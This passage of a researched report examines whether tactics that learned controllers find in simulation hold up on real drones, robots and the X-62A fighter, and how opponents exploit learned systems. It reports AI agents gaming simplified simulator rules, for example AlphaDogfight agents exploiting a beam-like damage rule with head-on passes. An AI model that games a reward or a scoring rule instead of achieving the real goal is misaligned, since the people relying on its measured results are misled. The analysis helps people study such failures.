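| Four learned drones | 3 races | 91% | |
| One learned drone against the champion | 5 races | 100% | 53% |
| Three learned drones against the champion | 4 races | 92% | 58% |

The 91% for four learned drones is close to the 90% in simulation, so the policy's ability to avoid its own copies seems to have transferred well. That is encouraging after the hybrid's effect in the earlier races, although a policy should be better at avoiding its own copies than other opponents.

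The learned drones finished ahead of Schaepper in every race but one, in which two of them collided and let him finish second. But the results don't show that they outmanoeuvred him. In solo flights from a standing start, he was about 1.1 seconds slower than the policy on his best first lap and about 1.0 second slower in his best time for the whole race. So he seems to have lost the time at the start, where he took off from a podium while the learned drones were already hovering. With a flying start, his best lap took 5.19 seconds and the policy's took 5.10. Once behind, Schaepper took more risks to catch up and often crashed. A pilot willing to settle for second place might have completed far more of each race.

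The drones overtook each other several times in the real races, but overtaking was uncommon because they all flew close to the fastest line. Geles and colleagues used the value network, which estimates future reward, to examine one overtaking move. The network gave low values to places directly ahead of the other drones along their expected paths, so the policy had probably learned to anticipate collisions instead of reacting only when a rival came close.

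### Pursuit and evasion

Drone pursuit is closer to a fight than racing is, because one side wins only if the other loses. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) flew two real 40-gram quadrotors, a pursuer and an evader, both controlled by learned policies. They trained each side against a growing collection of earlier opponents, with extra practice against difficult ones. In simulation, this worked better than training against only the latest opponent.

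The researchers made 42 real flights. Their main pursuer caught the evader in 27 of its 31 flights, against opponents ranging from a hovering drone to policies learned with other training methods. The main evader escaped in 8 of its 11 flights against other pursuers, including all three against a human, who steered with simpler commands and flew more slowly.

The rules differed between simulation and hardware in two ways that helped the pursuer, so these numbers don't measure the sim-to-real gap directly. In simulation, the pursuer made a capture by coming within 10 centimetres of the evader. Simulated drones could pass through each other, but real ones have propeller guards that can touch before their centres are that close. The team increased the capture distance to 15 centimetres on hardware, which makes the capture zone 3.4 times as large by volume. Real chases also lasted up to 12 seconds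 instead of 10, and at least two of the pursuer's captures came in the extra time.

The simulator did not model collisions between the pursuer and its target, so the pursuer could have learned to fly through the target without slowing down, which on hardware would mean ramming it. To prevent this, the team reduced the reward for captures at high closing speed. On hardware, the pursuer's median closing speed at capture was 0.73 metres per second, although it could fly at more than 4.

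*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a different task, in which the pursuer had to keep the evader inside a cone-shaped field of view. In simulation, the evader learned to dash past the pursuer and circle behind it, and the pursuer turned too slowly to keep it in view. This manoeuvre closely resembles the flank attack in the constructed game above. A similar manoeuvre appeared on real drones, along with rapid side-to-side movements that also broke the pursuer's view. The paper presents both as snapshots and gives no number of flights or success rate. In the simulated flanking example, the pursuer was scripted to always turn directly towards its target, so the manoeuvre may depend on that rule as well as on turning speed.

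Motion capture supplied the drones' positions, so the pursuer's blind spot was probably a rule applied to the tracking data, not the limit of a real camera. The flanking manoeuvre shows that the evader could get behind a real drone, but not that a camera would have lost track of the evader.

### Boxing robots

Physical robots have fought using learned behavior, but little has been measured so far. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to box. When self-play controlled the joints directly, the robots tended to fall before they could learn any tactics. The team therefore recorded professional boxers, which gave about 30 minutes of movements including mirrored copies, and trained a network to reproduce them. Self-play then chose among the movements this network could generate.

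Restricting the movements should also make simulator artefacts less likely. A policy limited to boxing movements has fewer chances than one that controls every joint to find a strange vibration that succeeds because of how the contact solver works. The robot could still learn bad timing or exploit the simulated force of a punch. The restriction also rules out sound tactics that no boxer performed.

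*RoboStriker* (Yin et al., 2026) reports successfully deploying its policies on real humanoids, but the win rates in its January version come from simulation. The full method beat the same method without its motion-quality term 82.41% of the time, averaged over 20 bouts. Twenty wins and losses cannot produce that percentage, so each bout must have contributed something more detailed than a win or a loss. Deployment shows that a robot can perform the learned movements, but measuring how well it fights would require results from real bouts.

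There is even less hardware evidence that team tactics transfer to real drones. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes drones that learned to switch roles and fly in formation in three-a-side matches, but its abstract mentions no real flights.

### Does the expected order hold?

The earlier ranking listed tactics based on position and energy as the most reliable, followed by those based on friction and contact, then those based on sensing, weapon effects and opponents' habits. The table below compares this ranking with the results from hardware.

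| Behaviour | What it mainly depends on | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Walking round a still opponent | Position | 10 of 10 trials |
| Getting up and scoring | Contact | 29 of 50, against 35 of 50 in simulation |
| Spinning on the corner of a foot | Friction | 11% slower than in simulation |
| Knocking a car aside | Contact | Seen, no success rate |
| Blocking at a gate | Position and the rival's response | Seen, no success rate |
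| Getting behind a pursuer | Turning speed and the pursuer's habits | Seen, no success rate |
| Avoiding copies of oneself | Familiar opponents' behaviour | 91% of the race completed, against about 90% in simulation |
| Beating the hybrid drone | An unfamiliar opponent's behaviour | 0 wins in 3 races, against 66% in simulation |

The top and bottom of the order look reasonable, because tactics based on position appeared on hardware in several projects and the biggest drop came from an opponent's behaviour. But the contrast between the last two rows suggests that opponent-dependent behaviour can transfer well if the real opponents act like those in training. The label "opponent's habits" covers both this case and the case where real opponents act differently.

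Contact tactics transferred better than their place in the predicted order suggested. The foot pivot kept most of its speed, and bumping a car aside worked at least once. One reason may be that these tactics had a large margin for error. The real robot turned 11% more slowly than in simulation but still far faster than with the scripted turn. Haarnoja and colleagues also trained the policy with random pushes and varied physics, which supports the earlier suspicion that engineers' efforts might make contact tactics more reliable than expected. KlaskTron's shots had a small margin for error and often missed.

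Most of the contests also avoided hard contact. The drone races treated collisions as accidents, and *AgilePE* bypassed the contact solver. The order's prediction about contact therefore still needs a test with repeated, forceful collisions. Boxing would test it if a team published results from enough real bouts.

### What the arenas make easier

These projects have hardly tested sensing or weapon effects. All of the racing, football and pursuit projects above used motion capture in their hardware trials. Geles and colleagues used 42 cameras that measured positions up to 400 times a second, and the learned drones received every competitor's location and velocity, while Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera. An opponent in such an arena cannot hide behind smoke or confuse a sensor, so the policy never has to work out where the opponent is.

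Less information can change the result. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues hid the evader's velocity from the pursuer in simulation, the pursuer became slower and made fewer captures. Geles and colleagues added measurement noise and sometimes hid opponents during training. This helps prepare for imperfect tracking, but an opponent that chooses when to disappear is harder to handle than random gaps in the data.

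The pursuit tests don't include weapons either. A pursuer makes a capture by getting close enough to the other drone, so it can succeed without carrying a net or damaging anything. A net would change the pursuer's weight and drag, and it would also have to open in time.

The machines also competed in places their designers knew in advance. Pasumarti and colleagues, for example, used the same track layouts for training and testing. Walls and boundaries also matter, since the main pursuer in the 42 flights lost two of them by leaving the arena, while an evader in open country could keep going. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues started every flight with a full battery, which made the comparison fairer but removed one difference between simulation and reality. Short contests have the same effect, because a 17-second race or a 12-second chase leaves little time for motors to overheat or damage to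 build up.

Even the clear results come from small samples. A drone with a 55% chance of winning each race has about a 5% chance of winning five in a row. Three races for each pair of policies are enough to reveal a dramatic failure such as the hybrid's, but too few to distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one. The car project's 20 races against each opponent are more informative, though they all used the same cars on the same track.

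Published results are also likely to overstate how often tactics transfer. Researchers have good reason to film a policy that worked and keep adjusting one that didn't. The hybrid's poor transfer is on record because it was a comparison policy, and KlaskTron is a rare case of a team describing its own first failure. The anecdotes about simulator glitches have the opposite bias. Neither kind of report gives the share of learned tactics that fail on real machines. To estimate that share, a team would need to list the tactics its policies used in simulation, before running any hardware trials, and then test every one on hardware.

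## What AI-flown aircraft have shown

Learned policies have progressed from simulated air combat to flying a full-size fighter jet in manoeuvres against a human pilot. These flights test how well a policy controls a real aircraft. But nobody fires live weapons at a crewed aircraft in a trial, so software or a referee decides who hit whom. A tactic that exploits a fault in the simulated gun can therefore succeed in the air as it did in the simulator.

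### From evolved rules to AlphaDogfight

Researchers were using simulators to search for new air combat tactics before deep learning. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) used a learning classifier system to look for novel manoeuvres at high angles of attack, where an aircraft's nose points well above its direction of travel. Such a system keeps a collection of if-then rules, gives credit to those that lead to good results and breeds new rules from them. Both sides learned, as in self-play. At high angles of attack, the air separates from the wings and becomes hard to model. A search that rewards winning may therefore find manoeuvres that depend on errors in the simulated aerodynamics, and only a flight can show whether they do.

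DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried modern methods in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which held their finals in August 2020. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one, close-range dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and trained opponents for the teams to practise against. APL's strongest agent learned by self-play, facing its more skilled past versions more often.

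The winning program came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. On the last day it beat Aurora Flight Sciences' program by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual reality headset. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's program, the runner-up, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

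Heron's program won mostly by turning towards its opponent at once, flying straight at it while firing, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the program had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, and that Banger never fired a shot.

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, was not sure what the result meant. He told reporters the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The contest's published rules can help narrow that suspicion.

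### What the simulated gun rewarded

The simulated aircraft fired no shells. Fortune (2020) described their weapon as essentially a laser beam. Pope and colleagues give the exact rule. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 910 metres) and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from the attacker's nose. The damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet was

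$$D = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

which rises from 0 at the far edge to 1 at 500 feet. Only the distance mattered. A target flying away, across or straight towards the attacker took the same damage, at any speed.

This rule makes a head-on attack very attractive. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 500 miles per hour each. Their closing speed $c$ is about 1,467 feet per second, so they cross the whole firing zone in 1.7 seconds. If one keeps its nose on the other throughout, the damage it does is

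$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500\,c}\,\mathrm{d}d \;=\; \frac{1250}{c} \;\approx\; 0.85$$

A single head-on pass, which is available from the first turn, removes 85% of a target's full health. An attacker that enters the zone from behind, closing at 50 miles per hour, needs about 8 seconds to destroy its target. An attacker already 1,000 feet behind needs only 1.25 seconds, and the target cannot shoot back, but reaching that position against a skilled opponent can take a long time.

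A head-on pass is risky because both aircraft can score. If they aim equally well, each has a roughly even chance of winning. But if one keeps its nose on target for 80% of the pass and the other for 40%, the more accurate aircraft does 0.68 damage and the other does 0.34, so the more accurate one wins during the second pass with health to spare. Heron beat its opponents in roughly this way, through more precise aim.

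That precision relied on information that no enemy would supply. Pope and colleagues list what the simulator told each program about its opponent: position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and even remaining health, all without sensor noise. At 1,500 feet, the edge of the cone is only 26 feet from its centre, so an error of 30 feet in the opponent's position could spoil the aim completely. DeMay and colleagues also call the perfect information unrealistic. Banger's headset displayed much of the same data, but he had to read it and move a stick, while a program could issue new commands 50 times a second. (He put the AI's adjustments at "a nanosecond level", but the interval was 20 milliseconds.)

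Lockheed Martin's agent shows how directly a reward can produce head-on attacks. It consisted of three separately trained policies and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. One policy earned reward for getting behind its opponent, the position pilots aim for. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent, whichever way the opponent faced, and Pope and colleagues write that these learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Heron trained its own agent, so Lockheed Martin's rewards don't explain how Heron's agent learned the tactic, but the same damage rule decided both agents' fights.

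### Which part of the attack was sound

Human pilots have good reason to be unfamiliar with such attacks, which training rules restrict. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) normally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in air-to-air training. Pilots must also stop a gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect within 9,000 feet. Aspect is measured from the target's tail, so this rule covers any attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. This edition appeared two years after the trials, but Javorsek gave FlightGlobal the same limits in 2020 and said the agents routinely broke both.

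These training rules exist mainly to prevent accidents, so the attack might still work in war even though it violated them. Javorsek welcomed the violations because one purpose of the trials was to explore tactics that the Air Force rejects as too risky.

The rules suggest that part of Heron's advantage over Banger was specific to its opponent. A pilot who has spent years avoiding head-on gun attacks has had little practice at surviving them. In the fifth fight, Banger changed tactics, manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, and lasted longer before losing. With more fights, he might have found an effective counter. But Heron's program had also beaten seven other programs that had not been trained to avoid head-on attacks, so human habit cannot be the whole explanation.

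The flight physics was probably the soundest part of the simulation. The trials used JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator that Pope and colleagues describe as generally considered very accurate, and both sides flew the same aircraft within the same limits. The simulation even helped the human pilot, Banger, by sparing him the physical strain of maneuvers of up to 9 g in his F-16, which in a real cockpit would have made it harder to watch his opponent and react.

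The table breaks the attack into its parts. The last column is a judgement based on the published rules, because nobody has tested the full tactic with real guns.

| Part of the attack | What it depends on | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Turning in at once to force a frontal pass | Speed and turning ability | Transferable tactic |
| Surprising pilots who train under safety rules | The opponent's habits | Opponent-specific exploit |
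| Holding the nose within 1 degree of the target | Exact knowledge of the opponent | Simulator artefact, unless sensors come close to it |
| Destroying the target in one or two passes | A damage rule without shells | Unknown until someone tests a gun |
| Passing within 100 feet | No penalty for debris, and perfect timing | Largely a simulator artefact |

The gun rule is less realistic for crossing targets than for head-on passes. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target. If the shells take 0.7 seconds, a target crossing at 500 miles per hour moves about 500 feet in that time, and a pilot who aims at its current position, as the simulated gun rewarded, will miss. In a head-on pass the target stays almost on the line of fire, so the beam is a better substitute for a gun. It still doesn't account for how many shells would hit in 1.7 seconds or what they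 would do. It also ignores ammunition limits, because the program scored just by pointing at the target.

Pilots also have a combat reason to keep their distance. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues write that a simulated fight ended when an aircraft lost all its health, an aircraft flew below 1,000 feet, or 300 seconds had passed. They do not list collisions or debris. At the closing speed above, a sensor delay of a tenth of a second would leave the opponent almost 150 feet closer than the policy's inputs indicated, which is more than the gap in Heron's narrowest passes.

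The basic tactic is probably sound, because a machine that aims better than its opponent and has no life to lose should accept a frontal exchange more readily than a human would. The 5–0 score under these rules doesn't show how often the machine would win with a real gun and real sensors.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA (2020) planned to test the algorithms next on actual aircraft, in its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE). During the trials, Pope and colleagues found that identical networks gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on two types of graphics chip. Repeated 50 times a second, this difference sometimes changed who won, which suggested that the move to real aircraft would be delicate. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, but no such fix exists for the difference between simulated and real air.

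The test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other types. A safety pilot on board can switch off the AI. In December 2022, three companies and APL flew their own programs on it. Its opponents and weapons were still simulated, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the programme manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Because the opponent was software, the flights could not reproduce the failure in the drone races, where a good policy crashed because a rival flew differently on hardware.

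In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a real opponent, a crewed F-16. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

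That is an achievement in control. A policy that had exploited badly wrong aerodynamics would probably have flown erratically in the first minutes, and the pilots would have taken over. The result also fits the expectation that tactics based on position and energy should transfer well. But the absence of an emergency shows only that the aircraft flew safely, not that the policy fought well.

Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines a flight. The total is nearly useless as a measure of the sim-to-real gap because Kohler doesn't divide it into corrections, new features and safety limits. Fixing a wrong parameter may also take only one line, while a harmless reorganisation can take thousands. The changes do show that ACE as a whole was not a case of zero-shot transfer. Engineers flew,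 made repairs and flew again, which is closer to the method of alternating simulation with hardware trials.

The company Shield AI describes such a repair in *Autonomy for the World*. It says its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a developing league of opponents. During early test flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb for limiting closing speed according to range, and the engineers added it to the training as a constraint. Shield AI claims that precision and safety improved immediately, but publishes no figures.

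One possible cause of the fault is that the simulated aircraft slowed down more easily than the real one, so a fast approach was safe only in the simulator. Another is that the simulation was accurate but the reward favoured speed, as AlphaDogfight's damage rule did. Lockheed Martin had foreseen a similar problem in 2020 and penalised its position-seeking policy for getting too close behind its target, because it might overshoot. A constraint on closing speed works whichever explanation is right, but it doesn't correct the simulator and may rule out fast attacks that would have worked.

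### What the dogfights left out

The War Zone, a defence news site, reported in April 2024 that the crewed F-16 sent its position and movement to the X-62A's AI over a data link formed by pods on both aircraft, so the X-62A did not have to find its opponent. Hefron said this data contained some noise and was less clean than in a simulator. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, called it perfect state data but said the team had still found "many deviations, many differences" from the simulation.

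Testing new aerodynamics and new sensors separately is sensible, because a failure involving both would be hard to diagnose. But an enemy won't transmit its position, and the X-62A had no sensors that could track an opponent in every direction. At close range, a nose-mounted radar covers only the cone in front of it, and ordinary cameras don't measure distance directly.

The Air Force plans to close that gap. According to Hefron, six F-16s in a related programme, Project VENOM, will be able to sense their surroundings. The Aviationist, a military aviation site, reported in February 2026 that the X-62A was also due to receive a radar. These changes should eventually test the part of AlphaDogfight's success that depended on perfect knowledge.

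Safety rules also kept the aircraft from trying the highest-scoring part of Heron's tactic. Shield AI lists coming within 1,000 feet among the conditions that would stop a fight, and in the nose-to-nose passes the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet. Under AlphaDogfight's damage rule, an aircraft closing from 3,000 to 2,000 feet can do 16% of the damage possible in a complete head-on pass. The other 84% comes in the last second or so, when aiming is hardest and the risk of collision is highest. The live flights therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the tactic that won the trials.

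The results of the dogfights are not public. Valpiani declined to say who won, citing national security. Shield AI says its agents had to achieve a kill rate above 90% from offensive starting positions and a death rate below 10% from defensive ones before live flight, but these thresholds don't measure how the agents performed in the air. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A during another engagement with a crewed F-16. Johns Hopkins APL presented the flight as a demonstration of ACE's progress, and it was a public sign of trust, but it did not reveal any win rates.

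Without win rates, outsiders cannot measure the sim-to-real gap. We know from the officials' remarks that simulation and real flight differed, but not whether the differences changed who won or whether any learned tactic stopped working.

### Evading a missile

In a later project on the X-62A, Have Remy, the AI had to evade a missile. This was the first time a Lockheed Martin AI system had direct control of the aircraft. According to The Aviationist, which drew on a company press release of 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin trained the AI in hours on billions of simulated missions, using an in-house engine called Supermassive. Students at the Test Pilot School helped define the scenario and tried the AI in a detailed F-16 simulator before taking it into the air.

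The company says that more than 100 test points, each a planned set of conditions to try in flight, showed "robust sim-to-real transfer". That is a larger sample than most of the robot contests had. The company gives no simulated or live escape rate with this claim. Its account also doesn't mention domain randomisation, so it is unclear whether the policy learned to cope with varied physics or with one carefully fitted model.

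Two details are promising. Engineers fed observations from live flights back into the simulation and could send an updated AI to the aircraft within hours. They also tried algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could warn a pilot that the policy is out of distribution before the outcome makes it obvious.

The account doesn't describe how the team represented the missile, but it was almost certainly simulated, since there were people on board the aircraft. This matters more for missile evasion than for most tasks, because whether an evasive turn works depends not only on the aircraft's motion but also on how soon the missile reacts, how hard it can turn, and how its seeker responds to flares or jamming.

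A constructed example shows how a manoeuvre that evades a simulated missile can fail against a real one. Suppose an aircraft turns at 8 g when the missile is 0.8 seconds from impact. In a simplified calculation, the aircraft moves about 25 metres sideways in that time. The simulated missile reacts after 0.6 seconds and can turn at 30 g, so it shifts only 6 metres in the remaining 0.2 seconds and misses by 19 metres. A real missile that reacts after 0.3 seconds has 0.5 seconds left, enough to shift up to 37 metres and hit the aircraft.

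If the AI flew this manoeuvre in a real aircraft against the simulated missile, with a pilot aboard, the aircraft would turn exactly as predicted and the missile would miss by 19 metres. The test would count as a success and every measurement would indicate that the policy had transferred, but the real missile would kill the crew.

### What a computed weapon hides

The same reasoning applies to guns, and it can be made exact. Let $\hat{x}$ be the flight paths that a policy and its opponent produce in the simulator and $x$ the paths they produce in the air. Let $\hat{W}$ be the rule that decides the winner in software, and $W$ what real weapons would decide. The full gap between the simulated and the real win rate splits into two parts:

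$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{W}(\hat{x})] - \mathbb{E}[W(x)] \;=\; \Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{W}(\hat{x})] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{W}(x)]\Big) \;+\; \Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{W}(x)] - \mathbb{E}[W(x)]\Big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of aerodynamics, control and timing with the weapon rule held fixed, which live flights with computed weapons can measure. The second bracket is the effect of the weapon rule on real flight paths. These flights cannot measure it, however many are flown, because they never use $W$.

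Suppose a policy wins 80% of its fights in the simulator and 74% in the air with a computed gun, but would win only 45% with a real one. The flights would reveal the 6-point drop from simulator to air, but even a thousand of them would not reveal the further 29-point drop. This split slightly overstates what the flights can measure, since a real hit would also change how the damaged aircraft flew afterward.

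The hidden part is likely to be larger for a learned policy than for a human pilot, because self-play trains the policy on the gun rule, while a pilot uses the computed gun only to keep score. Simulation optimisation bias therefore favours attacks that the rule overrates.

The table shows what was real in each programme.

| Programme | Aircraft | Opponent | Knowledge of the opponent | Weapons and hits |
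|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated | Simulated, flown by a program or a human | Exact | Computed |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Supplied by software | Computed |
| X-62A, from September 2023 | Real | Real F-16 with a pilot | Sent by data link, with some noise | No live fire |
| Have Remy, reported 2026 | Real | A missile, almost certainly simulated | Unpublished | Almost certainly computed |

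Each of the first three rows has more real parts than the one before, but none has real weapons. The 2023 entry for weapons is an inference from ordinary practice. The U.S. Air Force manual requires pilots who simulate gun attacks to fly without ammunition or with the gun made safe (the A-10 attack aircraft has its own procedures), and the reports call the dogfights mock engagements. The public accounts don't explain how the team decided which shots would have hit.

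One remedy that needs no new flights is to replay recorded flight paths with a better weapon model. Engineers could take the tracks from a nose-to-nose pass and replace the laser beam with shells that have a flight time, some scatter and a limited supply. If the AI's kills disappear, the tactic depended on the beam. The designers could then train the policy again with the improved gun model. Replaying flights this way catches only the errors that somebody thinks of.

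Live firing would be a stronger test. The Air Force fires real missiles in its weapon evaluation programmes, and a policy could attack an uncrewed target with a real gun. But ordinary tests may not include the kinds of shots a learned policy takes most often. Heron's program did much of its scoring with head-on gun attacks. If pilots never practise these, there are probably few recorded shots from that direction to check a gun model against. The most informative test would be to identify the policy's most frequent shots and fire those.

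## How opponents find new weaknesses in the field

A policy that passes every physical test can still lose to an opponent who studies it. The opponent may find a weakness they can exploit using only moves that were possible in training. Or they may use something the simulator lacks, such as a new action, an unfamiliar material or a way of disturbing a sensor. More training alone can remove only the first kind of weakness, as the earlier smoke-screen example showed.

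Most of the evidence about weaknesses inside the game comes from Go and robot table tennis. The evidence about actions and materials missing from the game comes mainly from a DARPA test and the war in Ukraine. As far as the published accounts show, only the Go programs learned by self-play. The other cases show how people adapt to a learned system, but they don't show self-play failing.

### Attacks on Go programs

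Go has no sim-to-real gap, because a program can reproduce its rules exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. With less than 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It did so by creating positions in which KataGo let a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

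The adversary that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Results like these help distinguish an exploit from superior play. An opponent that beats a policy but loses to players the policy beats must be using something specific to that policy, whereas a policy that loses to a stronger opponent may have no special weakness.

### Table tennis robots

The best-documented case on hardware is a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested it against 29 people it had never played. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to everyone in the two most advanced groups.

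The robot learned in a simulator by trying to return one incoming ball per episode, rather than by self-play against an opponent trying to win. Each ball's position, speed and spin came from recordings of people playing.

Changes from game to game are better evidence that opponents found weaknesses than the robot's losses to advanced players, who may simply have been better. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player. By the second game, the more skilled intermediate players had found weak points, above all underspin, the backward rotation that a chopping stroke gives the ball. The robot returned only half of the balls with some underspin and none with heavy underspin, but it returned 60% of balls with strong topspin. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the later games were significantly more likely to have won. They were also more skilled,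 though, so it is unclear how much discovering the weakness helped them.

The simulator included underspin, so the robot's weakness against it was part of the modelled game. Only 1,336 of the 14,241 rally balls in the final training set had underspin, about 9%, and a player who noticed the weakness could send far more. The team had fixed a similar problem with topspin by training a small extra layer of the network, but left heavy underspin for later work. The robot's arm also could not reach balls that landed very close to the net, a physical limit that retraining could not fix.

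The robot's rallying skills landed 67% of balls on the table in simulation but 43% in the matches (an average over 13 skills, weighted by how often the robot used each). D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between simulated and real physics and to opponents who sent harder balls than those in training. A match result cannot separate the two causes, because the opponent chooses many of the situations the policy faces.

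The robot also adapted to each opponent, updating its preferences among its skills after every shot. Its win rate against intermediate players recovered in the third game, which the team credits to this adaptation.

Sony's robot Ace has since reached a higher level, winning three of five matches in April 2025 against elite players with more than ten years of experience, according to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once, including Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. Like DeepMind's robot, Ace learned to return incoming shots, and Sony AI does not mention training it against copies of itself.

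Some players seem to have found weaknesses in Ace, Sony's table tennis robot. *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players*, an eWeek article, reports that Rui Takenaka, an elite player, found a way to confuse Ace even though it handled complex spin well. The results against professionals also hint at a weakness. Ono was the only player who never lost to Ace, although his best world ranking of 296 was the lowest of the four men's. Okano, with a best ranking of 179, lost every match. This looks like the pattern in Go, where a weaker player wins by exploiting a specific weakness. But there were few matches, and Ono played two weeks before Okano, so Ace may have improved in between.

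Every professional was facing Ace for the first time except Shiomi, who had a second session. She won a quarter of her matches in February and none in March. The extra experience didn't help her, although Ace may also have changed. Hirano said weaknesses are easy to spot in a human, but she had no idea what the robot was thinking. Professionals who could practise against Ace for months might do much better than these first meetings suggest.

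The rules of the sport also protect the robot. Ace measures spin by following the logo on the ball, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026). An opponent in a match must use the ball provided, but an enemy would not be bound by that rule and could use one without a logo.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes opponents evading a detection system by moving in ways its training data didn't cover. DARPA was developing the system to detect people approaching a squad, and US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the system's robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree.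 The system detected none of the eight.

The story is fairly well supported. Scharre's source was Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, whose quotations in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* read like an eyewitness account. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson did not dispute the result. The spokesperson said the test was apparently an early prototype trial in the Squad X programme, and that the next experiment had exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment.

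The published accounts don't report how often the system detected people who walked up to it normally that day, so there is no baseline. Eight misses in eight attempts are also compatible with a detection rate of up to 31% for such tricks. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts.

The detector learned from recordings of people walking and had no opponent in training, so the test is not evidence about self-play. A simulated hider might even have learned to hide under a box, as OpenAI's hiders learned to build forts, if the simulator had contained boxes and a realistic camera. The Marines had also supplied the training data, so they knew exactly what the system had seen, which an enemy usually would not.

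### Countermeasures in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming is one of the main ways each side defeats the other's drones. It can cut the radio link to the operator or block satellite navigation. One countermeasure, which involves no learning, is to control the drone through a trailing optical fibre, so that there is no radio signal to jam. These drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

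Another answer to jamming is to put machine vision on the drone. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares the camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards the match. Murdoch (2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russia has equipped its Geran attack drones to navigate by comparing the terrain with stored map imagery. Neither account mentions self-play, but jamming would also affect a policy trained by self-play if its simulator always supplied the drone's exact position.

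Machine vision then gave opponents something new to deceive. Russian supply trucks have appeared with bold black and white stripes since late May 2026, according to Sing Tao Headline's *俄军车外涂「斑马纹」迷彩抗乌无人机猎杀* (2026). The paint is probably meant to fool the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. Its operator picks an object, sometimes one that the software has flagged, and leaves the drone to strike it. The software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian military vehicles, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which draws on The Telegraph. This training used recorded examples rather than a simulated opponent.

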